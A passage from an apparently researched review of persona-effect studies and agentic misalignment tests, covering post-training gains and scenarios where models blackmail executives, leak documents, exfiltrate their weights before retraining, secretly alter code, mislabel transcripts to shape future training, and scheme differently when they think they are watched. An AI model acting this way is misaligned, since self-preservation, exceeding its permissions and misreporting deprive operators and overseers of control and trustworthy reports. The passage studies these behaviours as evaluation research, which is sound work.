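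To check, the researchers fine-tuned each pretrained model on both datasets, with three random seeds for each of the four combinations. Across 32 biases, models with the same pretraining resembled one another more than models with the same fine-tuning data did. Fine-tuning seems to have brought out differences that were already latent in the pretrained models. (OLMo and T5 also differ in architecture, so pretraining may not deserve all the credit.)

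### Persona effects and gains

*How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, by Zhou, Liu and colleagues, tests the same assigned personas on seven pairs of models, each with one pretrained and one post-trained checkpoint. All the models have 7 to 9 billion parameters. The 57 persona attributes range from age and religion to sleep quality and hobbies. Each prompt states one value of one attribute, such as "You accept moderate risk", describes a situation and offers two options, A and B. Each question asks for an opinion, a decision or a judgement of another person's behaviour.

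Each prompt begins with four example questions and their answers, so that the pretrained checkpoints respond with a choice, and the researchers read off the probabilities of "A" and "B" as the next word. They define a persona effect as the difference in log odds between two values of one attribute, $v_1$ and $v_2$:

$$d = \log\frac{p(A \mid v_1)}{p(B \mid v_1)} - \log\frac{p(A \mid v_2)}{p(B \mid v_2)}.$$

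One question offers a choice between joining a neighbourhood clean-up (A) and visiting an exhibition (B). Suppose, with invented numbers, that the pretrained checkpoint gives A a probability of 60% for an outgoing persona and 50% for a reserved one. The log odds are 0.41 and 0, so the effect is 0.41. After post-training the probabilities are 80% and 50%, and the effect is 1.39. The gain is the multiplier that takes the old effect to the new one, here 3.4. Suppose also that the effect of gender shrinks from 0.41 to 0.20:

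| | Effect before | Effect after | Gain | Predicted effect with one shared gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outgoing rather than reserved | 0.41 | 1.39 | 3.4 | 0.79 |
| Woman rather than man | 0.41 | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.79 |

The best single gain for both attributes is about 2, which predicts too small an effect for the outgoing persona and too large an effect for gender. Zhou and colleagues score such predictions with

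$$Q^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (y - \hat{y})^2}{\sum y^2},$$

where $y$ is an effect after training and $\hat{y}$ is its prediction. They also weight the terms so that each category of attribute and each type of question counts equally. A prediction of zero for every effect scores 0, and perfect predictions score 1. The shared gain in the example scores 0.64.

Two separate gains would fit these two effects perfectly, but extra parameters never worsen the fit to the data used to choose them. Zhou and colleagues therefore fitted the gains on 181 questions and tested them on 45 new ones. They fitted a separate gain for each of 171 combinations of an attribute and a question type. They report the improvement over one shared gain in points, where a point is 0.01 of $Q^2$. If training had only made every answer more confident by the same factor, the shared gain would capture the whole change, so an improvement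 indicates that training affected some attributes or question types more than others.

### What supervised fine-tuning and preference training changed

The average persona effect after training was between 0.76 and 4.96 times its earlier size, depending on the pair. The change also differed between attributes. In OLMo-3, SFT strengthened 157 of the 171 combinations, but gender effects shrank for all three types of question.

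| Pair | Improvement from separate gains (points) | Typical error with a shared gain (log odds) | Typical error with separate gains (log odds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3 | 3.10 | 1.054 | 1.010 |
| Tülu 3 | 2.11 | 1.094 | 1.053 |
| Qwen2.5 | 1.28 | 3.204 | 3.113 |
| Qwen3.5 | 1.13 | 0.575 | 0.560 |
| Qwen3 | 0.87 | 3.271 | 3.218 |
| Llama-3.1 | 0.07 | 1.026 | 1.025 |
| OLMo-2 | −0.02 | 1.079 | 1.080 |

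In the strictest test, only the improvements for OLMo-3 and Qwen2.5 were statistically significant. Only OLMo-3's remained significant when the researchers used a chat format, reversed the options or switched to a separately written set of questions.

Even in OLMo-3, separate gains improve the fit only modestly, reducing the unexplained share of the effects' squared size from about 38% with a shared gain to about 35%. Most of the remainder must come from differences between questions, or between values of the same attribute, that no fixed multiplier can capture.

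Three of the models have checkpoints between SFT and DPO. For each stage, the table shows the squared error that remains with one shared gain, as a percentage of the error from assuming nothing changed.

| | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 | 63% | 31% |
| OLMo-3 | 97% | 27% |
| Tülu 3 | 64% | 22% |

In OLMo-3, SFT changed the pattern of effects, while DPO mostly amplified the existing pattern. The published figures imply that the effects grew by about 46% during SFT, but the best shared gain was only about 1.17. During DPO they grew by 80%, with a best shared gain of about 1.74. The size of the change cannot explain this contrast, even though a small change might be easier to describe with one number, because the two stages changed the effects by similar amounts.

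The training data may explain this better than the training method does. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked the positions that Llama-3 and Qwen-3 models took on topics such as immigration. SFT on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, raised one Llama model's probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 38 percentage points. SFT on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions, made the same model more likely to express support. Preference training afterwards changed little, because the preferred and rejected responses in standard datasets usually took similar positions. When Bhatia and colleagues built response pairs with contrasting positions, preference training shifted the models' values too.

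Standard preference data is more likely to carry a clear signal about malice than about hobbies or tolerance for risk. The results of Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) fit this. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, they looked for directions in OLMo-3-7B's activations that correspond to four traits. The directions were detectable after 0.22% of pretraining, and adding them to the finished model's activations still brought out the traits. Impoliteness weakened during SFT, but evil and sycophancy weakened only during DPO.

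Moskvoretskii and colleagues had to change the prompt along with the training stage, because pretrained checkpoints don't reliably follow a system prompt. For those checkpoints, they replaced it with a third-person description of a character called Alex. Zhou and colleagues kept the prompt identical, which makes the comparison cleaner, but their main results for post-trained models therefore come from a format few people use. Their check in chat format suggests that this made little difference, at least for OLMo-3, where the improvement was 3.13 points instead of 3.10.

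### Gains borrowed from another model

If post-training changed persona effects in much the same way in every model, researchers could measure the gains in one model and apply them to others. Zhou and colleagues tried this with 42 transfers, one in each direction between every two of their seven pairs. For each transfer, they took the 171 gains from one pair, multiplied them all by a single number fitted on the target pair's data, and applied them to the target's pretrained effects.

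Predictions were worse with the borrowed gains than with one shared gain in 40 of the 42 transfers, significantly so in 29, and were never significantly better. OLMo-3's own gains had improved its predictions by 3.1 points, but gains from the other six pairs worsened them by 1.8 points on average. Errors in estimating the borrowed gains seem to explain little of this. In a simulation that added such errors to the target's own gains, they typically accounted for about 8% of the difference.

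Gains can look similar in two models and still transfer badly. Suppose two attributes have gains of 1.1 and 0.9 in one model and 0.9 and 1.1 in another. Because all four numbers are close to 1, the correlation between the two lists is 0.98 without subtracting the averages first. But using the first model's gains for the second gives an error of 0.2 for each attribute, twice the error from assuming that both gains are 1.

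A more flexible method fits two numbers to the target model's data, one for the average gain and one for the weight given to the borrowed differences between attributes. This removed all the significant losses but produced no significant improvement over a shared gain, with a median improvement of 0.03 points. The method can set the weight to zero, which makes it identical to a shared gain. Its better results therefore come mostly from measurements of the target model, and a researcher who didn't compare it with a shared gain might mistake them for successful transfer.

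Different organisations trained Llama-3.1 and Tülu 3 from the same pretrained checkpoint, but neither model's gains significantly improved predictions for the other. Their persona effects after post-training were still more alike than those of other models. Rescaled by a single number, one model's effects explained about 70% of the squared size of the other's, compared with a median of 47% across all 42 transfers. As in Itzhak and colleagues' experiment, shared pretraining left the finished models visibly similar, but it did not make post-training change their persona effects in the same way.

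### Reworded prompts and full profiles

Gains can also describe how persona effects change between two prompts. Zhou and colleagues fitted gains with some prompt templates and tested them on a reworded one, which described the persona in the third person as "the respondent". In all six pairs tested, gains relearned for the new wording predicted significantly better than the old gains with one adjustment. Changing only the four example answers did less harm, and the old gains still beat a shared gain in four of the six pairs. In a separate test on 16 attributes, gains measured in the context of one country remained useful for others in all five models.

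Rewording the prompt affected post-trained models differently. In Qwen3, the effects measured with the original prompt explained only 28% of the squared size of the effects with the new one. Multiplying all the original effects by the same number raised this to 81%, so the new wording had mainly changed how strongly the model responded to personas. In OLMo-3, the figure was 70% with or without this scaling, and separate multipliers raised it to 75%.

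Relearning the gains takes a lot of data. With only eight questions per attribute, the old gains with two adjustments usually predicted better than the relearned ones. The relearned gains predicted better in all 12 settings with 64 questions per attribute, but asking that many questions requires about 36,700 prompts for each pair of checkpoints.

All of these results come from prompts that state a single attribute, but many applications use long descriptions. Zhou and colleagues therefore took detailed synthetic profiles of people and added or replaced one line. In the pretrained checkpoints, a trait in a profile had only 2 to 10% of the effect it had alone. A trait that alone would move the probability of A from 50% to 73% might move it to about 51% inside a profile. The reported figures for post-trained checkpoints are similar or slightly higher, around 9 to 13%.

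Effects this small are hard to measure because language models usually run with rounded numbers to save memory. For the pretrained Qwen2.5, the typical rounding error was 0.079 log odds, larger than the typical effect of 0.064. When the researchers reran that model with more precise numbers, some of its results lost significance. The experiment also cannot show whether the effect shrinks because the profile is long, because the line is easy to overlook, or because the other details already suggest an answer.

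A smaller experiment crossed the persona's country, the United States or India, with a personal preference that was either relevant to the question or not. In the pretrained Qwen2.5, country mattered about equally in both cases. After post-training, it mattered only about half as much when the preference was relevant. Post-training had the opposite effect in Qwen3.5 and no clear effect in OLMo-3 or Llama-3.1. In some of these models, then, post-training changed how the two persona attributes interact.

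### Stronger responses and human opinion

Post-training makes most of these models respond more strongly to personas, but that doesn't necessarily make them better at simulating survey respondents. Zhou and colleagues compared the pretrained and post-trained checkpoints of eight models on American survey data. In all eight, the post-trained checkpoint responded more strongly to the persona, but in six it matched people's answers significantly worse. Qwen2.5's error rose by as much as 1.41 after post-training, which left it far above the 0.693 that a model would score by always answering 50%.

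Most of this loss in accuracy came from overconfidence. Suppose 60% of one group and 40% of another agree with a statement, and the model's probabilities are 95% and 5%. Dividing its log odds by about 7 gives the correct percentages for both groups. When the researchers fitted one such divisor for each checkpoint, choosing the more responsive checkpoint instead of the more accurate one made almost no difference. Overconfidence would also help explain why simulated Democrats and Republicans differ too much in other studies.

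Dividing a model's group differences by a constant can't correct them if the model has the groups in the wrong order. Zhou and colleagues split the human respondents in half and selected 141 group differences that were clear in the first half. The second half showed the same direction for 95% of them, while the post-trained models got the direction right for 57 to 70%. The pretrained checkpoints got 54 to 70% right, so most of this error was there before post-training. Only Llama-3.1 improved significantly, from 54% to 70%.

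It's unclear how far this applies to the strongest models, which are much larger than 9 billion parameters and whose makers rarely release pretrained checkpoints. The probability of "A" as the next word can also indicate a different choice than the model's written answer would. Finally, a gain can only multiply an existing effect. If an attribute has no effect in the pretrained checkpoint, its predicted effect after post-training is also zero, and any effect that post-training created would count as error.

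### Identities installed by fine-tuning

In these experiments the persona is in the prompt, while the effects of training are in the network's parameters. Fine-tuning can also put an identity into the parameters. In *What Happens When a Model Thinks It Is AGI?*, Rivera and Africa (2026) trained GPT-4.1, Qwen3-30B and DeepSeek-V3.1 to claim to be artificial general intelligence (AGI). The training data contained 600 questions and answers about the model's identity, mixed with 600 ordinary instructions. They trained a control version of each model to say it was an AI but not AGI. They kept the training data free of terms related to resisting shutdown, escaping or undermining oversight.

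They tested the models with Petri, a tool in which one model tries to draw out bad behaviour over a long conversation and another scores the transcript. The AGI version of GPT-4.1 averaged 5.35 for concerning behaviour, compared with 3.90 for the control. In one scenario, which revealed that developers were about to retrain the model, the AGI version sent a copy of its weights to an outside server in both runs. Neither the control nor the original GPT-4.1 did this. For the other two models, the AGI version's average differed from the control's by +0.25 and −0.10, both within the margin of error.

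The result for GPT-4.1 rests on 20 transcripts from ten scenarios, and on one training run for each version. The control may not be neutral, because it took harmful actions much less often than the original GPT-4.1 in a separate blackmail test. Learning to deny being AGI may therefore have changed the model too. The smaller effects in the other two models could also be due to their training method, LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged.

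It is also uncertain which identity the model acquired. A reader of the post objected that the training may have taught lying or arrogance, since public claims to have built AGI often sound like hype. This would be another failure of information equivalence. Rivera and Africa propose training another version that humbly claims to be AGI. They also accept that the model seems to be playing the role of an AGI, and that their method is far from how a model might really come to believe it is one.

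They build on *Consciousness Cluster* (Chua and colleagues, 2026), which compared an identity installed by training with one assigned in a prompt. Chua and colleagues fine-tuned the same three models to say that they are conscious and have feelings. GPT-4.1 then expressed preferences absent from the training data, such as sadness about shutdown and a dislike of having its reasoning monitored. A system prompt asking the original GPT-4.1 to act as if it were conscious generally shifted its preferences in the same directions, but much more strongly. That prompt tells the model to play a part, though, so the difference in strength may not come from whether the identity is stored in the weights or the prompt.

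The fine-tuned models in that study acted on their new preferences, for example by adding privacy clauses to a proposal on monitoring, only when someone asked for their contribution. The effects were again weaker in the two open-weight models. *When AI Says It Feels* (2026), which fine-tuned models on text about autonomy and self-preservation, also found that results varied by model. For instance, accuracy under user pressure and sycophancy did not change together in every model.

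Some consequences of installed personas are more predictable. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models to give unsafe advice on one topic and measured how often they gave it on others. If $p_{\text{in}}$ is the rate on the training topic and $p_{\text{out}}$ the rate on another, the results roughly follow

$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{out}}) = \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{in}}),$$

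where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With invented values of $\alpha = -0.5$ and $\beta = 0.5$, a model that gives unsafe medical advice half the time would give unsafe advice on home repairs 31% of the time. If the medical rate rose to 84%, the other would rise to 50%.

For each pair of topics, roughly the same line fitted models from different families and with different training settings, with some exceptions. For one pair, OLMo-3's slope was 0.16, while the other models' slopes were between 0.39 and 0.66. Updating only the last three layers usually made the slope shallower, so at a given rate of unsafe advice on the training topic, less of it spread to the other topic.

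These regularities are compatible with the failure of borrowed gains because the two studies predict different things. Mukherjee and colleagues predict the overall rate of one strong behaviour. The corresponding quantity in the study of gains is the shared multiplier, which also predicted fairly well, with a $Q^2$ between 0.62 and 0.79 on new questions. The finer pattern of which attributes training strengthens most did not transfer.

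A persona installed by training doesn't fit a design that treats persona and training as separate factors, because the two change together. When Rivera and Africa replaced the control with the AGI version, they changed both at once, so an analysis of variance could attribute the result to either. The same is true of the default assistant persona. Even a pretrained checkpoint may contain a deliberately chosen identity. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) introduces a persona, defined by a constitution of 35 articles, during pretraining. It then applies the same fine-tuning to every checkpoint, without a system prompt, so that later differences can be attributed to pretraining.

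Researchers could still cross an installed identity with assigned ones by asking both the AGI version of GPT-4.1 and its control to play a nurse, an engineer and an ordinary assistant in the retraining scenario. If the AGI version sent out its weights only when it had no assigned role, the behaviour would belong to the installed identity. If it did so in every role and the control did not, fine-tuning would have changed a disposition.

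## Blackmail and scheming scenarios: changing the pressure, the goal and the prompt

Like the retraining scenario in the AGI experiment, many safety tests give an AI agent a chance to protect itself or its goal by doing harm. The best known come from Anthropic, which reported in June 2025 that 15 of 16 models sometimes blackmailed an executive who planned to replace them. The same models did almost nothing harmful when the researchers removed two sources of pressure from the scenario.

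### Two pressures and a missing combination

Each model played Alex, an agent that reads a fictional company's email and can send messages without approval. In the blackmail scenario, the emails reveal that an executive is having an affair. In an espionage scenario, a competitor asks the agent for confidential documents.

The researchers varied two factors, a threat of replacement and a goal conflict. Under the threat, the agent learns that a new model will replace it that day. Under the goal conflict, the system prompt gives the agent a goal, usually to serve American interests, that the company is moving away from. The table shows how often each model took the harmful action in 100 runs.

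| Model | Blackmail, both pressures | Blackmail, threat only | Espionage, goal conflict only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.6 | 87% | 63% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 86% | 45% | 99% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% | 99% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% | 37% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 79% | 25% | 17% |
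| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 73% |
| GPT-4.5 Preview | 67% | 6% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 3 | 51% | 38% | 88% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 0% | 6% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 10% | 1% | 19% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9% | 0% | 76% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 0% | 44% |
| Average | 62% | 33% | 60% |

With neither pressure, no model blackmailed anyone, and the only leak was in a single run of Llama 4 Maverick.

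Anthropic's main report gives no blackmail rates for a goal conflict alone, so readers can't calculate the interaction between the goal conflict and the threat. Adding the goal conflict to the threat raises the average blackmail rate by 29 points, from 33% to 62%. If the conflict alone produces a rate of $x$%, the interaction is $29 - x$ points. The two pressures amplify each other if $x$ is close to zero. If $x$ is around 60, similar to the rate of espionage under a goal conflict alone, each pressure adds less when the other is present. The espionage figures can't replace the missing blackmail rates, because leaking documents to someone who asks for them is a different act from blackmail.

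A later replication on smaller models tested all four combinations of threat and goal conflict. Gemma 3 12B blackmailed the executive in 28% of runs with both pressures, 1% with the threat alone, and none with the goal conflict alone or with neither. Its blackmail, like Claude Opus 4.8's disclaimers when it played the librarian, occurred almost entirely in one combination. But in a follow-up, DeepSeek Chat blackmailed in 24% of runs with the threat alone.

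Each factor also changes more than one thing. Without a goal conflict, the agent has no assigned goal, and the emails describe the new model as sharing the agent's priorities instead of opposing them. GPT-4.1's fall from 80% to 0% could therefore come from losing its goal, from agreeing with the company, or from being replaced by a model that shares its priorities. Giving the agent a goal that the company shares would help separate these explanations.

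The choice of goal also affects the leak rate. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 eight different goals in the espionage scenario, each in conflict with the company's plans. The leak rate ranged from 2% when the goal was to put ethical principles first to 84% when it was to promote individual autonomy. The American goal used in the main experiments gave 57%, compared with an average of about 35% across all eight.

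### When the model calls the situation real

A model might behave differently if it recognises a test. To examine this, Anthropic added an instruction to Claude Opus 4's system prompt telling the model to work out, before acting, whether it was in an evaluation or a real deployment.

| What the model concluded | Runs (of 500) | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|---|
| Real deployment | 107 | 55.1% |
| Evaluation | 324 | 6.5% |
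| No conclusion | 69 | Not reported |

The researchers sorted the runs afterwards by whether the model had concluded that the scenario was real, instead of assigning that conclusion, so whatever led the model to it may also have led it to blackmail. The comparison therefore doesn't establish that believing in the scenario makes the model more dangerous.

An invented example shows how large a gap this can produce. Suppose the model gets absorbed in the story in a quarter of runs, and in those runs it calls the situation real 70% of the time and blackmails at the same rate. In the other runs it stays cautious and does each 5% of the time. Within each kind of run, its conclusion about whether the situation is real has no effect on blackmail. Yet across all runs, the blackmail rate is 59% when the model calls the situation real and 11% when it calls it a test, a gap almost as wide as the one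 Anthropic found.

The researchers did control whether the notice appeared, and it seems to have had a large effect. Opus 4 blackmailed in 16 to 30% of the runs with the notice, compared with at least 86% in the main experiments. The exact rate with the notice depends on what happened in the 69 runs without a conclusion. The notice may itself suggest to the model that it is being tested. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) asked four models a similar question in a scenario about covering up crimes, and found signs in the transcripts that models took the question as a clue that they were being evaluated.

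*Agentic Misalignment Deterrence*, from 2026, assigned this information instead of asking for the model's opinion. The researchers told three models that the probability of an audit was 0, 5, 10, 50 or 95%. Blackmail became less common as the stated probability rose, with reductions of 18 to 49 percentage points. In another condition, the prompt said outright that the scenario was a behavioural evaluation:

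- Claude Opus 4 hardly changed its behaviour.
- DeepSeek-R1 blackmailed somewhat less.
- Claude Sonnet 4 blackmailed about as rarely as it did when an audit was very likely.

If recognising a test had caused the whole gap in Anthropic's table, the label should have changed Opus 4's behaviour a lot, at least if the model believed the label. So comparing the model's stated conclusions probably exaggerates the effect of evaluation awareness.

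The audit result also has more than one explanation. The models may have responded to the risk of getting caught, or to a high audit probability as a hint that the operator cares about rules. Adding a consequence to the prompt doesn't seem to be enough to change behavior, because statements that blackmail would lead to layoffs or to the shutdown of other agents had no consistent effect.

A model may also read a statement without believing it. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained small models to treat any statement in a marked part of the prompt as something they already knew. With 10,000 training facts, the share of answers that relied on a new false fact without citing the prompt rose from 9% to 86% on simple questions. In principle, an experimenter could use this training to assign the belief that a scenario is real. It did not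 help in their first alignment tests, because the small models often already acted as if ordinary test prompts were true.

Researchers can also intervene on the model's activations. In Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a method for reading activations as words showed "fake" and "fictional" while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was reading the blackmail emails, before it had written anything. Suppressing the activation patterns linked to evaluation awareness raised the rate at which the model blackmailed the executive from 0% to about 7%, still far below the rates of 2025. Because the experimenter controls this factor, the result is better evidence of a causal effect than the model's own conclusions are. But suppressing the patterns may affect more than evaluation awareness, since a model could also use the concept of "fake" to judge whether an email is honest.

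### The position in 2026

In May 2026, a follow-up tested 22 models from nine developers on blackmail, leaking documents and a scenario in which the agent can let an executive die. The researchers kept the story the same and changed the system prompt. One version told the model not to endanger people or misuse personal information, and another said all strategies were acceptable. The table shows blackmail rates, including those for two smaller models from an earlier round of the same project.

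| Model | Safety instruction | Original prompt | Permissive prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Ministral 8B | 8% | 18% | 68% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15% | 28% | 61% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 91% | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 10% | 95% | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 64% | 99% | – |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 73% | 94% | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | 99% | – |

Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 also stayed at 0 or 1% under every prompt the researchers tried, including one saying that no human would review the agent's actions. Gemini 3.1 Pro, however, blackmailed in 95% of runs with the original prompt, so the improvement doesn't extend to all developers.

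The effect of the system prompt depends heavily on the model. The safety instruction lowered the rate by 85 percentage points in DeepSeek V4 Flash and by 14 in Gemini 2.5 Flash. The rate in Claude Opus 4.7 was already zero, so the instruction could not lower it.

A rate of 0% in a famous scenario is hard to interpret. Anthropic published these scenarios in 2025, so newer models may have seen them in training, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 openly identified the scenario as a test in at least some runs. For similar reasons, Anthropic left the full results of an expanded version out of Claude Haiku 4.5's system card, the company's published report on the model's testing. According to the passage Willison quotes, the model often said it was in a test, and Anthropic didn't trust its behaviour to represent what it would do in a real case.

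Anthropic's explanation of why its older models misbehaved involves the persona. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more in a research sabotage scenario when the AI had a name other than Claude, though misbehaviour was still common when it was called Claude. A different name is a very small change of persona. The agent in the original 2025 experiments was called Alex, so the rates reported there may include an effect of the name.

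Kutasov and colleagues attribute the problem mainly to a gap in post-training. Nearly all of the safety training for Claude 4 consisted of ordinary chats, without the tools an agent uses. They think that in an unfamiliar situation the model fell back on what pretraining had taught it about AIs in dramatic stories. Training on fiction about well-behaved AIs supports this explanation, because it reduced misbehaviour even though the stories were not about blackmail.

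Their training experiments also show that a lower rate of misbehaviour in the test does not always mean a better disposition. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on similar scenarios in which the assistant behaved well reduced its misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the training responses also reasoned about ethics, the rate fell to about 3%. Training on a much smaller set of conversations, in which the assistant advised *users* facing ethical dilemmas, worked as well on the scenarios and better on a broader assessment. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on scenarios like those in the test and almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training.

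New scenarios still produce serious failures. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that secretly altered research code, helped a user conceal fraud, gave transcripts false labels, and coached an employee to disclose confidential information. In the research scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered in 11 of 20 runs and Kimi K2.6 in one. The other ten models never did so in 200 runs, although many stopped or changed the work without permission and told the team. In the fraud scenario, DeepSeek V4 tampered with records in all 20 runs and Claude Opus 4.8 in one.

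Lynch and colleagues advise against ranking models by these figures. While searching for failures, they adjusted the scenarios to particular models, so a low rate may only mean that they didn't find the version that would affect that model.

Their labelling experiment gives clearer evidence about cause because it changes one thing at a time. A model had to say whether another AI had followed its operator's instructions. In all 18 transcripts the AI had refused on ethical grounds, so the correct label was "non-compliant". The prompt then stated how developers would use the labels:

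| Stated use of the labels | Wrong labels, Claude Mythos Preview | Wrong labels, Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Train future models against behaviour labelled non-compliant | 85.6% | 74.4% |
| Train future models against behaviour labelled compliant | 16.7% | 3.3% |

With no stated use, Mythos Preview was wrong 27.8% of the time. The transcripts and correct answers were the same throughout, so the stated consequence must have changed the labels. This looks like a preference about what future models will be like. That preference may not extend to other topics, since the researchers chose refusals that Claude models tend to approve of. Rewording the task with a stricter definition of compliance also cut Mythos Preview's wrong labels from 85.6% to 6.7%, mostly because the model then declined to give a label.

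### Prompts written to provoke and prompts from real products

The permissive prompt in the 22-model study resembles the language developers use to make agents persistent, but is blunter. In *Understanding when and why agents scheme* (March 2026), Hopman, Elstner and colleagues compared passages written to provoke bad behaviour with passages from real products. They define scheming as an agent covertly taking a harmful action in pursuit of a goal such as avoiding deletion or gaining resources.

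The experiments separate factors that belong to the agent (the model, the system prompt and the available tools) from those that belong to its environment (the stakes, the degree of oversight and how much the agent's work influences the outcome). They used four fairly realistic settings, most with 100 runs per condition.

With an ordinary system prompt, the models almost never schemed, even when all the environmental incentives favoured it. The only exception was Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which schemed in 3% of runs in one setting by falsifying figures in a budget task. The models mentioned that they might be in a test in only 0 to 2% of runs, though they could have noticed without saying so.

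The researchers then added short passages that encouraged the agent to be independent and to pursue its goals. In the budget setting, Gemini 3 Pro responded as follows:

| Passage added to the system prompt | Scheming rate | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | – |
| Written to provoke, from earlier safety tests | 91% | 88 points |
| From the Comet web browser | 59% | 56 points |
| Most other passages from products | Near 3% | Close to zero |

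The measured effect of the system prompt thus depends on which passages the researcher chooses as levels. A study that compares no passage with a provocative one would report an effect of 88 points. Suppose another study samples ten passages from products, and nine leave the rate at 3% while the tenth raises it to 59%. The average rate would be 8.6%, so the reported effect would be less than 6 points. Both figures could be correct because the studies average over different profile distributions. The smaller figure is a better guide to typical use for a developer. The larger one shows how bad the effect of an unusual prompt could be, and the browser passage shows that such a prompt can occur in a real product.

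The measured effects of the environmental factors also depend on which prompt is held constant. Because scheming was so rare at baseline, Hopman and colleagues studied these factors with the browser passage in place. Removing the threat of deletion then lowered the rate from 59% to 3%, and reducing the agent's influence on the outcome lowered it to 7%. With an ordinary prompt, neither change could have lowered the rate by more than 3 points.

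Some of the changes had effects that are hard to reconcile with a stable goal. Removing one editing tool reduced scheming from 59% to 7%, but with every tool removed the rate was 63%. Telling the agent that a user would check its work later sometimes raised the rate, by up to 25 percentage points. Based on the models' reasoning, Hopman and colleagues suspect that the warning made the agent think of an opportunity it would otherwise have overlooked. They conclude that associations in the prompt drive much of this behaviour and that careful strategy plays a smaller role.

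### Self-preservation or instructions

An agent with a goal has a reason to avoid replacement even if it doesn't care about its own survival, so the blackmail emails may not show a fear of death, though they often read that way. Critics argue that the apparent self-preservation comes from the system prompt, which tells the agent to pursue a goal it couldn't pursue if it were replaced. A model that puts that instruction first is following its prompt badly, which is a different fault from wanting to survive.

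GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 fit this argument well. Both blackmailed in most runs that had a goal conflict and a threat. When the researchers removed the goal and the conflict but kept the threat, both blackmailed in at most 1% of runs. The smaller models that needed both pressures also fit the argument. In other experiments on five newer models, explicit rules about which instructions take priority reduced harm more the more specific they were, while simple warnings did little.

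Claude Opus 4's behavior is harder to explain this way. It had no assigned goal in the threat-only condition, and the emails said that its successor would have the same priorities, yet it blackmailed in 86% of runs. In this condition, the models sometimes reasoned that self-preservation was important in itself. In other runs they distrusted the emails' claim about the successor, or invented a rule that allowed them to protect themselves. Anthropic suspects a mixture of causes.

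Even in that condition, the system prompt told the agent to consider what its situation meant for its ability to keep pursuing its goals, which may have affected the results. In an informal test, a critic rewrote the story to be more realistic and found that Opus 4 often schemed to avoid replacement. Without the instruction, the model showed no sign of self-preservation in ten runs. But deleting the instruction from Anthropic's original scenario did not stop the blackmail. The instruction's effect seems to depend on the story, but ten runs are too few to estimate how strongly.

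The instructions explain nearly all of the behaviour in some models but only part of it in others. A better test would cross three factors that the original prompts partly combine: whether the agent has a goal, whether the prompt tells it to think about its future, and whether the company will replace the agent.

### Existence proof or disposition

Anthropic's researchers rewrote the scenarios' prompts until Claude Sonnet 3.6 and Claude Opus 4 were more likely to misbehave, and they closed off the honest alternatives. This method is reasonable for an existence proof, which needs only one situation in which a model does serious harm without being told to. The proof holds even though the story is contrived, because developers don't want their models to blackmail people in contrived situations either. The control runs strengthen the proof by showing that finding a secret wasn't enough to make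 the models blackmail someone.

The same method can't show how common the behaviour is. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, notes this limitation in work that deliberately searches for bad behaviour. If a disposition is an average over a stated range of situations, the blackmail rates can't estimate it, because they come from a few situations that researchers chose for their high rates. If it is the rate under a reference prompt, the control condition is the better candidate for that reference, and the rate there was zero.

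A model's blackmail rate is also a poor guide to how often it does other kinds of harm. In the 22-model study, Qwen 2.5 7B never blackmailed anyone but leaked documents in 49% of runs. Kimi K2.6 blackmailed in 71% of runs and let the executive die in 4%. No single tendency to do harm under pressure would produce both patterns, although the scenarios also differ in their emails and tools.

Still, the results are some evidence that the models' dispositions differ. Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4o read the same emails under the same two pressures, but Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in 96% of runs and GPT-4o in 15%. Something in the models must account for that difference, even if the prompts favoured finding the behaviour in Claude. The models could differ in their values, in how literally they take an assigned goal, or in how readily they play along with a story.

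It could also be a difference in ability. Llama 3 8B never blackmailed, but its output became incoherent under the permissive prompt, so its record may reflect incompetence more than restraint. With the original prompt, by contrast, Ministral 8B mentioned the possibility of using the affair in 99% of runs but acted on it in only 18%. *SchemeArena* (2026) separates incompetence from restraint by testing whether agents scheme of their own accord and, in other runs, whether they can carry out a scheme when the prompt guides them.

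Lynch and colleagues want developers to share a fixed set of scenarios in future, so that the scenarios don't favour any company's models. Averaging a model's results over such a set would come closer to measuring a disposition, provided that researchers choose the scenarios before they know which ones lead to harm.

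## Twelve features of the situation varied at once

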